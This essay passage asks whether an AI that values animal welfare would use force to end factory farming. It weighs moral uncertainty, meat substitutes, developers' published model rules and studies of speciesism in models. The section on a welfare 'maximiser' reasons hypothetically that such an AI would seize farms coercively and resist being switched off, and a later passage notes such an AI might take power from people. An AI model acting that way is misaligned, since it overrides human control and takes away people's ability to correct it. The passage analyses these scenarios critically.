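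Bostrom wouldn't accept the death of humanity even if morality required it. He suggests giving up nearly all of the universe to hedonium but keeping the Milky Way for people and animals. Häggström objects that the other galaxies would become hedonium either way, so they can't justify sparing this one. Keeping the Milky Way might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings in place of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference but doubts that it is consistent with giving morality great weight. The same objection applies to the argument that herders could be exempt from a ban because most farmed animals would go free anyway. Freeing those animals does nothing for the herders' goats, so only the herders' own need can justify the exemption.

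### Obeying rules, or asking what people would want

Developers who feared these outcomes could forbid the AI to coerce people, whatever it calculated. It could still buy out willing farmers, invent better substitutes for meat and show people what happens in the animal sheds. Where voters and farmers kept refusing, as in Switzerland and Sonoma County, the farms would stay open.

Such a rule is hard to write. A strict version would stop the AI from pulling a man off a dog he was torturing, so most people would want exceptions for rescue or law enforcement. Each exception raises the question again of which animals it covers. The rule also protects farmers less than it seems to. If cheap cultivated chicken drives a farmer out of business, he loses as much as a farmer whose farm the state buys, but he gets no payment.

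Yudkowsky proposed a third approach, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. The AI would work out what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect, and then do that. If reflection would turn nearly everyone against cages, the AI would end them. Today's farmers and diners might still experience this as force, because the agreement would have come from idealised models of them. If people would still disagree after reflection, as they might over backyard hens, the AI would have no clear instruction to act.

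Only humans' wishes count in Yudkowsky's version. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* compares this to consulting only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Those left out might do well if the people consulted were kind, but nobody would accept that gamble for themselves. Moret treats factory farming as evidence that people's reflective wishes might neglect animals too. That evidence has limits, since extrapolation is meant to correct what people do without thinking.

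Moret's alternative would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including future ones once they exist. The AI would model how a squirrel's preferences would change if the squirrel could understand and reflect, without altering the squirrel. Yudkowsky worries that animals' wishes might be alien or violent, since predators want to hunt. Moret answers that the prey's wishes would count too, and that the wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest any creature has.

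Moret doesn't discuss closing farms by force, but his proposal makes it much more likely than Yudkowsky's does. People make up about 1.5 per cent of all living people and farmed animals. Even if the AI weighted every person and animal by median welfare range, people would have less than a fifth of the total weight. Farmers who wanted to keep their cages would be heavily outweighed. Moret would call this fair, because he thinks animals have a democratic claim to a say in decisions that affect them, but someone who thinks people may veto the use of force against themselves would see it as a takeover.

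### An AI that doubts its own ethics

A careful AI might be unsure which moral theory is right and act on an average of them. Suppose it is 60 per cent confident in a theory that adds up welfare, and 40 per cent confident in one on which closing farms by force wrongs the farmers. Suppose also that good substitutes would steadily empty factory farms over two years without force.

Closing the farms at once would spare the animals those two years, but people would go without until the substitutes arrived. On the earlier figures, that is a net gain of 302 million units, or 181 million after multiplying by 0.6. Waiting would be better only if, on the second view, the wrong to farmers were worse than a loss of 453 million units. That is about 740 units for each of the 613,000 farms estimated earlier, as much as the loss from 60 deaths. Few opponents of compulsory closure think it is that bad, so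 doubt alone wouldn't protect farmers from closure.

Theories of rights don't come with units, so weighing rights against animal suffering depends on an exchange rate that somebody has to invent. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested a different method, an imaginary parliament in which each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain. Delegates who cared about animals would want to end animal farming, and those who cared about farmers' rights would oppose seizing farms, but both could accept substitutes for animal products and generous buyouts. An uncertain AI that reasoned this way would have a strong reason to try substitutes first, so it matters a lot whether they would work.

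### Whether cheap substitutes could end farming

The first burger grown from cells, in 2013, cost about $330,000. In 2021 the chemical engineer David Humbird estimated that even a large factory would spend about $37 on each kilogram of cultivated meat. UPSIDE Foods now matches the price of premium organic chicken, but ordinary chicken is still much cheaper.

Regulators in Singapore, the United States, Israel, Australia and New Zealand have each approved at least one cultivated meat product since 2020. Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023, and at least seven American states, including Florida and Texas, have banned its sale, some for only two years. An AI that supplied cultivated chicken in Florida would be breaking the law, so even offering people an alternative to farmed meat may lead a government to use force.

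Price may not be the main obstacle. In a 2023 review for Rethink Priorities, Jacob Peacock tested the popular idea that most people would switch to plant-based meat if it matched animal meat on price, taste and convenience. He concluded that these three factors don't mainly determine what people eat, since habit and social pressure matter too, and that most consumers would still eat mainly animal meat. In a survey of over 1,800 Americans by Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk, 72 per cent of those who picked a burger at equal prices chose farmed beef and 5 per cent chose cultivated. Beef kept a majority even when the alternatives cost half as much. The purchases were hypothetical, and few respondents could have tasted cultivated meat, so the results reflect first reactions more than the habits people would have twenty years after it reaches the shops.

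People who expect AI to transform the economy disagree about what it would do to farms. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* argues optimistically that because brains use energy and add nothing to the meat, the best way to make meat is no more likely to require a creature that can suffer than the best way to make a chair. It adds that people like meat, not factory farms, and that those who are nostalgic for real animals will want cows in a field rather than hens in a shed.

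Sceptics reply that AI would make ordinary meat cheaper too, through automated sheds, better breeding and cheaper feed. Once ordinary and cultivated meat both cost next to nothing, they argue, a small difference in price won't change what people eat, and those who prefer natural food will keep buying meat from animals. One sceptical forecast from 2026 gives an 80 per cent chance that advanced AI would make cultivated meat possible and, if it does, a 40 per cent chance that meat produced without living animals would supply most of the market, or 32 per cent overall. A more optimistic forecaster puts the second probability at 70 per cent, which raises the overall chance to 56 per cent.

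The March 2026 debate on the EA Forum showed a similar split. Voters' opinions varied widely but leaned against the claim that animals would do well if people did. Many voters pointed out that technology has so far made people richer and farmed animals worse off. Others expected great wealth to make factory farming pointless.

Shrimp may be the hardest farmed animals to replace with substitutes. Substitutes save the most when an animal wastes most of its feed on growing bones and moving about. Cattle waste much more feed than farmed shrimp, which need less than two kilograms for each kilogram they gain. Substitutes could therefore work best for cattle, whose lives are among the better ones on farms, and worst for shrimp, one of the two largest groups of farmed animals.

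On this evidence, premise 6 is probably true if ending animal farming means closing every farm, because some people will want real meat at any price. But substitutes could change the kind of force needed. If they replaced 90 per cent of factory-farmed food, about 2.3 billion animals would remain, and the people who still ate them would be a minority, like South Korea's dog-meat eaters, and much easier to outvote than meat eaters are now. An AI that wanted farming to end could make substitutes good enough for most people and leave the ban to parliaments. Fines and inspectors would enforce it, and the public could vote to reverse it.

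### Whether a maximiser would wait

An AI that cared only about the total might not wait for substitutes. By the earlier calculation, a two-year wait would be as bad as 25 million human deaths, while ordinary policing of the closures might kill fewer than a thousand people. Given those numbers, it would seize the farms now and supply the substitutes later.

Resistance could reverse this. Governments might go to war over their food supply or try to switch the AI off. A maximiser would have a strong reason to avoid being switched off, because it would expect to do enormous good later, perhaps for wild animals or for people who don't exist yet. If that future good were worth a hundred years of the gain from closing the farms, an extra 2 per cent chance of losing it would cancel the gain from acting two years early. An AI that could be stopped therefore has a reason to avoid force, even if it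 values its own survival only for the good it could do.

That reason weakens as the AI gets stronger. If nobody could stop it, its plans would face no such risk. But a stronger AI would also develop better substitutes sooner. If they took two months, the harm from waiting would be about 25 million units, as much as from two million deaths. That is a twelfth of the earlier figure, but still far more than the expected toll of policing. So a maximiser with no rivals would probably use some force even then, unless it could change people's appetites faster than it could close their farms. It would probably still make sure first that nobody went hungry.

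### What developers tell their models about animals

Nobody has built any of these agents, but developers already write rules for how their models should treat animals. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's guide to how its Claude models should think and behave, gives Claude an unranked list of values to weigh, including the welfare of animals and all sentient beings, people's autonomy, and the rule of law. Harm to non-human beings also counts against helping with a request. But Claude shouldn't lecture people who haven't asked for ethical advice, so it should normally provide a roast chicken recipe when asked for one.

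Claude should also hold actions it takes on its own initiative to a higher standard than actions people request. Anthropic puts safety above Claude's other ethical values because it worries that it will fail to give Claude good values. Where Claude sees further than people do, Anthropic hopes it will help them see better, which points to persuasion. A few "hard constraints" apply whatever Claude concludes, and one forbids helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Anthropic explains that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test than judgement, though they can work badly in unforeseen situations.

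OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, are more explicit about enforcement. The 2025 version bars models from pursuing the enforcement of laws or morality for its own sake, and gives vigilantism as an example. A superintelligence that followed either company's rules would be close to the rule-bound agent and would leave the farms to human law.

Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, so tests of how models behave matter too. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models recognised 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34 per cent morally wrong. They condemned fur in 49 per cent of cases and meat in 28 per cent, much as people in Western countries do. Newer and more capable models were no more likely to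 object. The test is harsh, since someone could think it wrong to kill pigs for leather but not wrong to like a jacket.

In a second experiment, Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven models questions that psychologists use on people. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on a seven-point scale of speciesism, against about 3.6 for American adults. Yet when only one of two sinking boats could be saved, they nearly always chose one human over 100 dogs or pigs. If each pig had ten good years left and the person had fifty, the 100 pigs would together lose about ten times as much welfare as the person, using the median estimate of pigs' welfare range, so a welfare maximiser would have saved the pigs. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference between them, although people still favoured the human. This suggests that the models weigh intelligence more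 heavily than species, though the questions drew attention to intelligence, and the surveys may have been in the models' training data.

Four models were asked to continue sentences about killing or eating animals. They went along with it 59 per cent of the time on average when the animals were pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95 per cent of the time when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. An AI with these attitudes might well act to protect dogs, but it is hard to imagine it using force to shut down a chicken farm.

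### Training a model to be more compassionate

Developers could try to change this. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 artificial documents styled as institutional reports, which described AI assistants as naturally developing empathy for non-human beings. They trained a second copy on sample conversations in which an AI gave compassionate answers. The first copy scored 76.8 per cent on 26 questions about situations affecting animals, and the second scored 40.4 per cent. Another AI marked the answers.

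The advantage didn't last. After 2,500 ordinary training examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent, and after 5,000 there was no significant difference. Commercial models get far more ordinary training than that, so a company would have to keep reinforcing the lesson. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the conversations.

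The training's side effects are more relevant to the question of force. The training did not significantly change the model's scores for seeking power or for accepting correction by people, and it made the model more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned. These results are encouraging, but they come from questionnaires given to a small model. They don't show what a far more capable AI with the same compassion would do if it were able to close the farms.

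### Whether teaching AIs to value animals is dangerous

Some AI researchers doubt that this kind of training is safe even for animals. An AI that has learned to improve the lives of farmed animals might keep farms running that would otherwise have died out, so that it has lives to improve. A rule against altering animals' genes could stop people from breeding animals that feel less pain. Strong concern for animals might also make an AI more willing to take power from people who mistreat them. Sceptics of the first worry reply that an AI that misread its goals that badly would be a disaster for everyone, whatever it had learned about animals.

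Moret has a similar fear about his own proposal to include every sentient being. A small mistake, such as a sign error, could make the AI pursue the opposite of what they all want. Campaigning for the proposal could also provoke opponents into building something worse for animals. He thinks the reasons for including animals are strong but is unsure that anyone should try it in practice.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that impartial concern for welfare is itself dangerous. If AIs can feel more pleasure than people for the same resources, an impartial utilitarian would have to favour AIs over people, and might risk human extinction to do so. He thinks such views are far more common among people at AI companies than among the public, and that the government should keep these views from guiding AI. He instead proposes "eigenism",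 the view that how much individuals care about each other should depend on how closely connected they are.

His critics answer that disliking a conclusion doesn't refute the principle behind it, and that slaveholders would also have disliked the conclusions of impartiality. They add that most utilitarians in AI work hard to prevent human extinction, and that care based on connection also has ugly results. They point out that in one of eigenism's published estimates, the family dog has about three quarters of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

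Hendrycks's warning fits the maximiser well, since an AI willing to seize farms for the hens' sake might seize everything else for the sake of happier machines. It is much less apt for an AI that weighs animals' suffering but is not allowed to coerce anyone. Eigenism would also restrain the AI, but mostly by making it care less. A caged hen has close ties to hardly anyone, so an eigenist AI might have little reason to help her even when it could do so without force.

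Removing concern for animals carries a risk as well. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* warns that customers may complain when an AI criticises what they eat, and that companies may respond by training models to be indifferent to animals. Models can generalise strangely from narrow training. After researchers fine-tuned one on 90 harmless-looking biographical details that matched Hitler's life, it began to behave like Hitler. A model that learned to ignore suffering whenever most people ignore it might apply that lesson to human suffering.
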